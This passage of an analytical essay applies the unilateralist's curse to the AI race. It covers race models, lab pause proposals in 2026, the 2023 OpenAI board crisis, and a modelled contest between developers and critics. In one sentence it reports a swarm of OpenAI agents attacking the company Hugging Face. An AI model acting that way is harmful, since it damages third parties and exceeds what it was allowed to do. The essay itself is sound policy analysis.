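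The label matters because the remedies differ. Players who compared evidence about their safety could correct a false saviour premium, but they would still want the prize. Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize. With *D* = 10 in the example above, promising the follower 40% of it would raise the threshold for moving first from 1.25 to 6.25, the level at which the two players together gain. He also suggests making developers post a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is 2*D*, but Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller sum would still discourage some early deployments.

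### A trap or a disagreement?

People have also argued about whether the labs are in this kind of race. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sharpe (2025) claimed that they face a coordination problem. He wrote that everyone might privately agree that racing ahead without safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead.

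Matthew Barnett disagreed in the comments. He started from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society weighs faster growth against a higher chance of extinction. Barnett argued that a lab cannot impose the risk of extinction only on outsiders, as a factory can when it dumps waste into a river, because the lab's own engineers and investors would die too. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people everywhere. He thought the labs move fast because they believe the risk is low or the benefits are large, and he considered this an ordinary disagreement about facts and values.

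Another commenter replied that the people in charge care a great deal about who wins. Some of them fear what a rival would do with so much power. A company whose models are a few months behind might also lose money while its competitors earn margins of 50%. Such a company may accept slightly more risk than its competitors to stay ahead, and count only the risk it adds. Its competitors then do the same from a higher starting point. If the accepted risk starts at 2% and each decision adds one percentage point, nine decisions bring it to 11%.

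Barnett conceded that competition can push labs to take more risk, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to show that AI was developing faster than society should want.

Barnett and Tan both start from the fact that a catastrophe would hit everybody. Barnett thinks this gives each laboratory a reason to be careful, while Tan thinks it has no effect on a laboratory's decision. They disagree about whether one laboratory's caution would prevent the catastrophe and how much of the prize goes to the winner. In Tan's own model, no prize would be large enough to make anybody race if the follower received half of it. Barnett is probably right that cures for diseases would spread widely, but the companies are competing for profits and power, which would not.

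### What the laboratories asked for in 2026

Barnett proposed a test of his view. If laboratories really wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for international limits while moving as fast as they could. As far as he knew in 2025, no laboratory was lobbying for such limits.

In June 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together, as Quartz (2026) reported. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was sincere. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that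 he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His essay also pointed readers to an open letter named Pacing the Frontier. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
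3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Musk was more guarded. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

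In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked on 30 November for legislation that includes a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the period would last about 60 to 90 days and that a public agency could extend it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

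Anthropic had meanwhile loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So Anthropic gave up a promise to pause alone and then campaigned for rules that would slow everyone, which is close to what Barnett said a trapped laboratory would do.

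Amodei's call for a slower race may have other explanations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made it, and a company in front may benefit from rules that hold everybody in place. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint after the November essay, arguing in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that established companies would end up writing the rules and shutting others out.

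Amodei's account also supports Barnett's case. He says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He changed his mind after progress sped up in the summer of 2026 and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If that is true, Anthropic did not lobby for a slowdown earlier because it did not yet want one. The laboratories may have disagreed about the facts at first, and become trapped in a race once some of them came to agree.

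The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole. Altman and Musk endorsed less than Amodei proposed, and OpenAI reportedly worked against state audit rules, which is evidence to the contrary.

### The dispute over pausing alone

In a comment on Sharpe's post, Carl Shulman argued against a unilateral pause. He said that if the United States slows down without a firm international agreement, its lead over China shrinks, which leaves less time for safety work later, when AI is more dangerous and the time would be more useful. He compared such a pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He still favours international agreements, and wants governments to be able to restrain their own companies.

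A commenter called Larks suggested three ways Shulman could be wrong. The other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful. It might pause too, because it had less reason to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He accepted that a country that copied would lose some speed, but expected the gap to narrow anyway.

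Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, disagreed and thought that even a unilateral pause would make the world safer, because competitors would no longer have American research to imitate. The United States set a partial precedent when it ended its offensive biological weapons programme before the international ban of 1975, and its example helped to bring the ban about. But biological weapons offered far less profit than companies expect from AI.

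Much depends on what China would do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead induces other companies to race. In Tan's model, *q* then depends partly on the player's own actions. A lab that cites its rivals' speed as an excuse should therefore consider how much of that speed is a response to its own.

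Shulman's argument is also about countries, and applies only partly to companies. If one American laboratory stops, the others carry on, so the national lead shrinks by at most the gap between the top two American laboratories. For the same reason, one laboratory's pause gives the world less extra time than a national pause would.

### What happened when laboratories held back

Anthropic tried a limited unilateral pause in late 2026. It postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that the company needed time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continued, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

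According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks because some of its research continued.

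Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it released new models on 9 November, during the delay. The author still believes the company moved something, because it had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

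Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. The waits Amodei wants required by law would total roughly 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two he says could greatly reduce the danger. The difference between the two totals is a fair measure of how much less Anthropic thinks it can wait alone than under such a law.

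Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave its own models' safety as the reason for its pause in training and did not wait for its rivals to stop.

These decisions count somewhat against Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage, yet Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for slowing down. A warning shot can change a laboratory's estimates of both its own safety and the damage, and only the damage cancels out in Tan's model. But the restraint was modest, and Amodei still insists on staying ahead of authoritarian states, which is consistent with Tan's argument.

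Competitors copied Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators more readily than its training delay, the more demanding measure. OpenAI quickly matched the promise. Within hours of the delay's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports. After only a few days, it is too early to tell whether others will eventually follow Anthropic, but so far the argument that a rival would go ahead anyway has held for Google.

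### Acting alone and settling the outcome alone

In these disputes, "unilateral" can mean that a party acts without waiting for the others to agree, or that its choice decides the outcome whatever the others do. The unilateralist's curse requires both. A lab that releases a system capable of harming everyone meets both conditions, but a lab that pauses while its rivals continue meets only the first.

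In the Oxford model, if one of five laboratories drops out, the chance that someone undertakes a harmful initiative (*V* = −1) falls from 57.8% to 49.9%. The chance that everyone misses a good one (*V* = +1) rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%. One laboratory's pause changes both chances little, so the restraint argument is a very weak reason against pausing. Shulman's worry about losing a lead is a separate objection, which would apply even if every laboratory judged the risks perfectly.

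A laboratory that is far ahead can delay the next system by pausing. If its nearest rival is three months behind, nobody else can build that system during the first three months of the pause. After that, others can go ahead without it.

The situation is different when a pause depends on everyone joining, as in Anthropic's proposal of June 2026. In this spoiler case, any laboratory whose participation is necessary can prevent the pause by carrying on as before, and so decide the outcome for everyone.

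## When is the person who intervenes the unilateral actor?

A critic who could halt a laboratory single-handedly would be in much the same position as a laboratory that could deploy single-handedly. If the system would have done more good than harm, stopping it is the spoiler case of the unilateralist's curse, and the critic is in the role of Þökk.

### The case against the critic

Only a few organisations can build frontier AI, but many people worry about it. Suppose a system would be very good for the world (*V* = +2, with the same errors as before). A single critic would wrongly judge it harmful about 2% of the time. If any one of five critics could stop it, the chance that at least one would is about 11%, and with 100 critics it is 90%. Critics' errors are surely not independent, because they read many of the same arguments. But even with a correlation of 0.5, there is a 38% chance that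 at least one of the 100 stops the system.

Critics as a group may also tend to be pessimistic about AI, because people who expect it to go well have little reason to learn how to obstruct it. The correction that Bostrom and colleagues recommend to people deciding alone applies to critics too, so anyone about to shut down a laboratory would have to ask why nobody else with the same opportunity had done so.

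A mistaken halt could lead to deaths. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a vaccine would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay led to 50,000 deaths. Delaying AI could do similar harm. Later generations would lose little if AI's medical breakthroughs came ten years late, but many people alive now would die before they arrived. A delay would also postpone the protection that Aaronson hopes AI will provide against other dangers.

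Grace thinks that narrower AI systems, like those that existed in 2022, could still do a lot for medicine. That would reduce the losses from a halt, but only if the halt were precise enough to spare those systems.

Even an intervention that fails can do harm. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers seeing safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. In that case, a critic with no power over a laboratory would still have made a decision for other critics. If any of a hundred activists can stage a stunt that makes the whole movement look dangerous, the boldest of them determines its reputation, and colleagues who have spent years winning legislators' trust may quickly lose it.

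Grace objects to calling such campaigns a betrayal of friends in the industry. She says that many AI researchers are worried too, and that none of them has a moral right to endanger the world. She would describe the problem as a risk that the industry will punish its critics. Her correction is fair, but the industry may still punish critics who had nothing to do with the campaign.

Some people who want a pause fear that campaigning for one will backfire. To convince governments that AI is dangerous, campaigners have to convince them that it is powerful, and some governments may conclude that they should build it first. Something like this has already happened with companies. According to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, Bostrom's 2014 book inspired Musk and Altman's concerns about AI, and the two men presented OpenAI as a defence against a malicious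 superintelligence. A government that drew the same conclusion could do more damage than a start-up because it has more power.

This argument was stronger a few years ago. By the autumn of 2026, Trump and China's Global Times had both dismissed Amodei's plan for a slowdown, so they hardly needed a petition to learn that AI mattered. Campaigners can still draw more government attention to AI, but that could lead to a treaty as well as a race.

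### Is slowing AI down a drastic step?

Grace wrote her essay partly because, when anyone suggested slowing AI down, people she knew thought of sabotage or terrorism and dropped the subject. Under the heading "Restraint is not terrorism, usually", she lists far more ordinary options. Critics could persuade researchers and funders to work on something else, help laboratories agree in advance on when to pause, or ask governments to limit the supply of computing power. They could also change how scientists publish, as the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues did in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

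She also argues that restraint is not radical, because societies often hold back technologies that would be valuable. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning, which hardly any country pursues even though governments never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. These examples are good evidence that a slowdown need not be extreme, but weaker evidence that a lone critic may impose one, since most of the restraints came from laws, professional rules and widespread public distaste.

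Grace remarks that trying to impede somebody else's project "can feel like it has a higher burden of proof" than working on your own. She lists this feeling among the motives that may wrongly put people off the subject. If you block your neighbour's driveway, you owe an explanation that your neighbour doesn't owe for parking there. The feeling makes sense in cases like this, where the project is its owner's private business, but it makes less sense if the project might kill you.

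The Oxford model doesn't support a higher burden for critics either, because its formula treats undertaking and spoiling alike. Anyone who wants to hold critics to a higher standard needs a separate argument, such as that people have a right to develop technology until somebody shows it is harmful.

Grace isn't very worried that regulators will misunderstand AI, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work. This makes a slowdown easier to achieve, but it also helps her opponents' case, because it means that people who understand AI poorly can stop a good system as easily as a bad one.

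### Which interventions can settle the outcome?

Interventions differ in how many other people have to agree before anything happens.

| Intervention | Whose agreement it needs | What it can settle without further agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Public argument | Everyone who would have to act on it | Nothing |
| Petition or lobbying | Supporters, then legislators or the company | Nothing |
| Resignation | Nobody's | Whether the critic takes part |
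| Leak | Nobody's | Whether the information becomes public |
| Board vote | Enough fellow directors | Who formally runs the company |
| Blockade | A few participants | Whether one site can operate for a short time |
| Sabotage | Few people's or nobody's | Whether one facility or project continues, until somebody repairs it |

The restraint argument hardly applies to public argument, petitions or lobbying, because critics who use these have to persuade other people, who act as a check on the critics' judgement. If the most pessimistic of a thousand critics writes an alarming essay, readers can ignore it, and legislators can reject a bad proposal. Most of the options on Grace's list depend on persuasion in this way.

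A person can resign without anyone's permission, but resigning usually decides very little for other people. Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He told nobody until war broke out, then confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. His decision to speak in 1939 had consequences for everyone, while his decision to leave ended only his own work on the bomb.

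Leaks are riskier because nobody can take the information back. In another of the Oxford paper's examples, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb. An AI critic who published a dangerous method to prove it existed would take the same kind of risk.

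Blockades attract attention, and some members of the group Stop AI have faced criminal charges over protests at OpenAI's offices. But a blockade that stops work at one laboratory for a day delays its next system by about a day and doesn't slow its rivals. Sabotage is much closer to the danger described in the Oxford model, because one person can plan it in secret without hearing any objections. It may also injure people who had no say in it. Even a successful attack on one laboratory would leave the others working.

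Critics therefore seldom have the power to settle anything important alone. In November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board appeared to have it.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as its chair. Both men sat on the six-member board. The other four members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre at Georgetown University.

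The directors had the formal authority to do it. OpenAI's announcement (2023) described the board as the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company and whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. According to *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), investors had no seats on the board, and the board was not obliged to consult them.

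The stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Sutskever gave a fuller account when he testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had sent the independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

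More evidence came out when the case went to trial in 2026. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

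The directors chose Murati as interim chief executive and seem to have expected little trouble. Sutskever had not thought that employees would feel strongly either way. Brockman quit, and McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that he and Altman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Monday, more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft if the board did not resign. Good Morning America gives a later count of nearly all 800. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

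Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but OpenAI's board did not warn Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, before firing Sam Altman. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" when he testified, according to Courthouse News. Jones (2023) reports in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was run. Microsoft also announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella later said he had helped Altman return because he feared that OpenAI's staff would leave en masse.

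OpenAI's executives told the directors that unless Altman came back, the company would be destroyed, which would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these qualified. He also recalled brief talks about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and said the other directors supported the idea more than he did. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner denies both that she arranged the call with Anthropic and that the other directors supported a merger.

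On 21 November, four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to rehire him. McCauley and Toner resigned, while D'Angelo stayed on. The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle which side had been right. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

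### Who acted alone?

None of the four directors could have removed Altman alone. If they needed a majority of all six members, and Altman and Brockman would have voted no, any one of the four could have blocked his removal by voting no. In the Oxford model, four independent judges would all wrongly favour a harmful step (*V* = −1) about 0.06% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a single judge. Within the board, the decision therefore followed the kind of procedure the principle of conformity recommends.

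But the four did not judge independently. They relied on a memo that drew mostly on Murati's evidence, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked its claims with other people it named. One claim concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but he did not know whether the model had gone through it. If all four votes had depended on the same mistaken evidence, they would have been worth no more than one, and the risk would have returned to 15.9%. The real figure was probably in between, since the directors also had their own experience of Altman. McCauley, for example, had been on the board since 2018.

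After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had removed him without making a full inquiry or letting him respond. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

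The directors did have a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sharing evidence is the simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it can also warn the person the critics want to stop. The directors could still have questioned a few of the witnesses Sutskever suggested in his memo, but he recalled no discussion of this.

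The board acted unilaterally towards OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, in that it did not wait for their agreement. But it was not a decisive actor, because they undid its decision within days. Altman was not decisive either, because he could not reinstate himself and depended on hundreds of employees willing to leave and a company rich enough to hire them. No single employee could have forced the board to give way. Microsoft came closest to being decisive, since its offer made the employees' threat credible, but the offer would have achieved much less if the employees had been happy to stay.

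Altman may have acted unilaterally before the board did. At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. If so, he bypassed the people who were supposed to check his judgement, which is what critics of the laboratories complain about. But the jury did not decide whether the allegation was true, and Sutskever had learned of it second-hand.

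It is also unclear how far the directors were trying to make AI safer. Understanding AI, writing before Altman's return, assumed that they believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. WilmerHale concluded that they had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to their decision to remove him. OpenAI published this conclusion while announcing its full confidence in Altman, so it had an interest in how people saw the affair. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. These accounts can both be right, since a board needs to trust its chief executive to know whether he is being careful.

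If the directors wanted more control over OpenAI, they ended up with less. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that they might have made the right decision but undermined their own goals by carrying it out badly. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was dissolving her team. She had seen the company turn from research towards products over several years, so it might have dissolved the team anyway.

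The affair may have hurt other critics. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. In the forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, commenters wrote that Altman now had very strong control over OpenAI, and regretted that some people who did good work there seemed to dislike the movement. The thread does not show that the firing caused this dislike, but it is the kind of damage Byrnes feared.

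### Do mavericks deserve more freedom?

If the directors had waited for staff and investors to agree with them, they would probably never have acted. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* warns against making such caution a general rule. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who treated an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm. The essay also notes that the 2013 version of the Oxford paper admitted that the principle of conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church. People who defy a consensus already risk losing friends, jobs and sometimes their freedom, and the author thinks the principle would add another obstacle.

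Despite their concession about the historical record, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scientists may need the principle more now than before the Enlightenment, when scholars faced heavy pressure to defer to the Church. Scientists today win honours and prizes for originality, so there may be little to restrain someone who acts alone.

Some of the famous examples may not test the principle. A commenter on the essay points out that the model applies only when everyone is pursuing the common good, whereas Galileo and the Church had different values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed. Another commenter thinks mavericks have become more dangerous, arguing that if one inventor had not created the machine gun, somebody else would have done so slightly later, but some future inventions could end human history. Others reply that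 people in every age have thought their own time exceptional.

The essay's defence of mavericks favours neither the dissident nor the bold developer. An entrepreneur who builds a system that most people fear also defies a consensus, and can claim Semmelweis as a predecessor just as a whistleblower can. Thomas Austin was a maverick too when he imported his rabbits. If people with unusual judgements deserve more freedom to act on them, then the laboratory may deploy more readily and the activist may obstruct it more readily.

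A critic might answer that a developer who goes ahead can expect revenue and prestige, whereas an employee who objects may lose a career. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse most needs correcting where little else discourages people from acting alone, and on this view that describes the developer more than the employee. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on who gets rewarded today, not on what mavericks have achieved in the past. It is also less convincing for an activist whose friends admire boldness.

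The essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where caution is warranted, and says that people who urge inaction should point to specific harms. A critic who puts frontier AI in the same category as weapons would need to explain what harm a particular system might do. A laboratory that wants activists to stand down would likewise need to specify what people would lose if its next system were delayed.

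## What does the model say when both sides can act alone?

Some developers may be able to deploy a system, and some critics may be able to stop it, without anyone else's consent. The Oxford model covers each group separately but not a contest between them. The extension below is only an illustration and does not come from any of the published papers.

### Five developers and five critics

Suppose five developers can each deploy a system whose true value is *V*, and five critics can each try to block it. All ten have the same motives as the agents in the Oxford model and, like them, make independent errors in estimating *V*. A developer deploys the system if its estimate is above zero, and a critic tries to block it if their estimate is below zero. Each attempt to block succeeds with probability *q*, and one success permanently prevents every developer from deploying the system.

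At least one developer wants to deploy with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)^5, as in the one-sided model. Each critic tries to block with probability 1 − *F*(*V*), and so stops the system with probability *q*(1 − *F*(*V*)). The system goes ahead if a developer wants it and all five critics fail to stop it:

P(deployed) = [1 − *F*(−*V*)^5] × [1 − *q*(1 − *F*(*V*))]^5

| Chance that one attempt to block succeeds (*q*) | A harmful system (*V* = −1) is deployed | A good system (*V* = +1) is deployed |
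|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 46.7% | 96.1% |
| 0.25 | 17.8% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 66.1% |
| 1 | 0.006% | 42.2% |

If the critics are powerless, the outcome depends on the developers' optimism, and harmful systems often get through. If every attempt to block succeeds, the outcome depends on the critics' pessimism, and the world loses a good system 57.8% of the time. The bias therefore comes from whichever side can settle the outcome.

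Critics who each have a 5% chance of succeeding do more good than harm here, reducing the chance of a harmful deployment by about 11 percentage points and the chance of a good one by about 4. But enough weak critics can add up to a veto. With 100 of them, a good system gets through only 45.1% of the time, close to the result for five critics who always succeed.

When *q* is about one quarter, the two mistakes are equally common, at roughly 18% each. The opposing sides' biases then cancel out, but the sides still err more often than one person deciding alone, who makes each mistake 15.9% of the time. A majority vote among five would make each mistake only 3.1% of the time. No value of *q* brings the combined rate of the two mistakes below that of a single judge, so such a contest is a poor substitute for comparing evidence.

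Opposite biases don't reliably cancel either. Suppose developers overestimate *V* by half a standard deviation and critics underestimate it by the same amount. At *q* = 0.05, a harmful system then gets through 66.3% of the time instead of 46.7%, because the developers have most of the power. At *q* = 1, a good system gets through only 15.8% of the time.

These results also depend on one block stopping all five developers, which few real interventions could do. If each critic watches a different developer and can stop only that one, but always succeeds, a harmful system gets through 12% of the time and a good one 99.8%. A harmful system now gets through only if a developer and its own critic both misjudge it, while a good one gets through if both members of any of the five pairs judge it correctly. An outside auditor who could veto one company's releases would have roughly this power.

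### How much should each side hold back?

Bostrom and colleagues advise agents to judge an initiative as if their own decision will settle it. When two sides oppose each other, the effect of this advice depends on how much power each side has.

Suppose that each of the five developers and five critics forms a correct impression of the system 75% of the time, and that they all start out thinking it equally likely to be good or bad. If critics are powerless, the decision of a developer with a favourable impression matters only if the other four developers have unfavourable impressions. The chance that the system is good is then under 4%. If any critic can certainly stop the system, the developer's decision matters only if the other four developers have unfavourable impressions and all five critics have favourable ones. The chance that the system is good is then 90%, so the developer can go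 ahead.

A critic with an unfavourable impression initially gives the system a 25% chance of being good. If blocks always succeed, this critic's block matters only when some developer wants to deploy and the other four critics have let the system pass. In that case, the system has about a 97% chance of being good, so the critic should not block it. If each block has only a 5% chance of success, the others' failure to stop the system is very weak evidence that it is good. The chance rises only to about 33%, so the critic should still try to block it. Critics who are certain to succeed therefore need to be much more cautious about blocking than critics who would probably fail.

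These figures assume that the other nine act naively on their own impressions. If everyone makes the same correction, people can no longer infer what others think from their silence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes this puzzle, and Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, shows that it has a stable solution.

Armstrong considers agents who want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Because they are identical, they all adopt the same rule, which gives the probability of acting on each possible observation. He proves that if they adopt the best such rule, no agent can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The proof works because the expected outcome changes linearly as one agent changes its probabilities.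 If one agent could improve the outcome by shifting its probabilities, then all of them could improve it by shifting theirs slightly in the same direction, and the original rule would not have been the best.

If the rule has agents act at random some of the time, one agent can change its own probabilities without worsening the expected outcome, as long as everyone else follows the rule. That agent could even act every time it has a favourable impression. If a second agent does the same, the proof no longer rules out a worse expected outcome.

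Developers can deploy and critics can block, so the two sides are not identical. The same argument still works if each side has its own shared rule and both sides want the same thing. In practice the argument doesn't help much, because the two sides would have to agree on how accurate their judgements are and how likely a block is to succeed. Armstrong adds that the agents might do better still if they could take different roles, which usually requires them to communicate.

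### Renaming the initiative

The calculation treats deployment as the initiative, so developers undertake it and critics spoil it. It could just as well treat preventing deployment as the initiative. The value of prevention is *W* = −*V*, so a critic who estimated *V* at −0.3 now estimates *W* at +0.3 and undertakes prevention. A developer who estimated *V* at +0.4 now estimates *W* at −0.4 and spoils it. Substituting −*W* for *V* gives:

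P(prevented) = 1 − [1 − *F*(*W*)^5] × [1 − *q*(1 − *F*(−*W*))]^5

For the harmful system, *W* = +1. With *q* = 0.05, the chance of deployment is 46.7%, so the chance of prevention is 53.3%. Renaming the initiative doesn't change anyone's estimate, decision or chance of success, so the probabilities stay the same. This holds for any number of developers and critics.

A slogan such as "do not act alone" restrains developers if deployment is the initiative, and critics if prevention is. The principle of conformity avoids this problem because it covers both undertaking an initiative and spoiling one. The slogan "do not settle the matter alone" would fit the model better.

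How much power critics should have depends on how bad it is to lose a good system compared with deploying a harmful one. Suppose good and harmful systems are equally common. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best value of *q* is about a third. If deploying a harmful system is ten times as bad as losing a good one, the best value is about three quarters.

### Can institutions manage the conflict?

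Armstrong argued in his 2016 response to the Oxford paper that society often doesn't need individuals to correct their own errors, because courts, politics, markets and universities set biased people against each other and still produce fairly good results. The calculation above supports him only in part. Opposition can remove a bias, but courts also have a judge or jury who decides after hearing both sides, so neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer can decide the case alone. Without a judge, five developers and five critics still make each mistake about 18% of the time, even when their powers are well balanced.

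Armstrong also expects international negotiation to restrain people who could act alone. His example is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. He says most cities could probably afford it, but thinks it very unlikely that one would start over the rest of the world's objections. He expects governments to share their estimates of the costs and benefits and negotiate until every powerful country at least grudgingly accepts the result.

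Armstrong is less confident about areas where institutions are weak. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those reviews suited ordinary research but weren't designed for work with a small chance of causing a pandemic. In the 1920s, governments were poorly equipped to catch the harm from leaded petrol, so Armstrong thinks its designer should have taken much more care.

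If regulators are too weak to stop a reckless release, probably nobody will review a critic's plan for sabotage either. Armstrong says people who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits.

### The free driver

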